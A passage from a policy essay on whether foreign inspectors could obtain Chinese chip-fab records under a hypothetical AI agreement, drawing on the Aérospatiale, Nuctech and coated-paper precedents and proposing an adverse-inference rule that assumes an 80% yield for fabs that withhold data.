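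European companies have been in Nuctech's position too. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American judges could order the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale to produce evidence held in France, although a French law made the disclosure a crime. The Court told judges to weigh the interests of both countries. Geopolitechs argues that American courts have usually favoured disclosure.

The Commission's answer is strong for the mailboxes in the Nuctech case, because its officials stayed in Europe and asked European companies about emails that staff used for their daily work there. If the Commission could not obtain those emails because they were stored in China, any company could avoid an investigation by moving its server. The answer is weaker for the loan records of banks in China, which may never have passed through a European office.

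A fab's production records would differ even more from the Nuctech mailboxes. Wafer logs describe work done by engineers and machines in China, so a foreign government that demanded them would have little basis for claiming that they belonged to a local business. China's objection would be strongest for these records. If the hypothetical fab had a sales office in Rotterdam whose staff could open the production database on their laptops, the General Court's reasoning might apply to the logs too, so a careful fab would block that access in advance.

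The sovereignty objection does not apply to inspections China has freely accepted, since agreeing to a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty. It is less clear whether it applies to American end-use checks. MOFCOM consents to each visit, but a Chinese official could reasonably say that consent given under threat of a blacklist is not very free. The US government could reply that it may choose who receives American exports, and that a company can avoid the checks by not buying those exports.

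### When the records stay closed

A foreign government that cannot get a record can still act without it. In a 2010–2011 investigation of Chinese coated paper, Chinese banks withheld loan documents on confidentiality grounds. According to Geopolitechs, the Commission replaced the missing figures with much higher interest rates from elsewhere, concluded that the paper makers had received large subsidies, and later won in court.

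An AI agreement could adopt a milder version of this rule. Suppose the invented fab declared 10,000 finished wafers but refused to disclose its yield or its chip count. The inspectorate could assume a yield of 80%, the top of the plausible range, and count 480,000 chips against China's limit. If the fab had actually made 300,000, it would lose 180,000 chips of its allowance each month, which would give it a good reason to open its records. The rule would put no pressure on a fab that really had an 80% yield, and it would depend on the fab reporting its wafer count honestly. China would also have to accept the rule in the treaty, because it objects in the Nuctech case to this same kind of penalty for obeying its secrecy laws.
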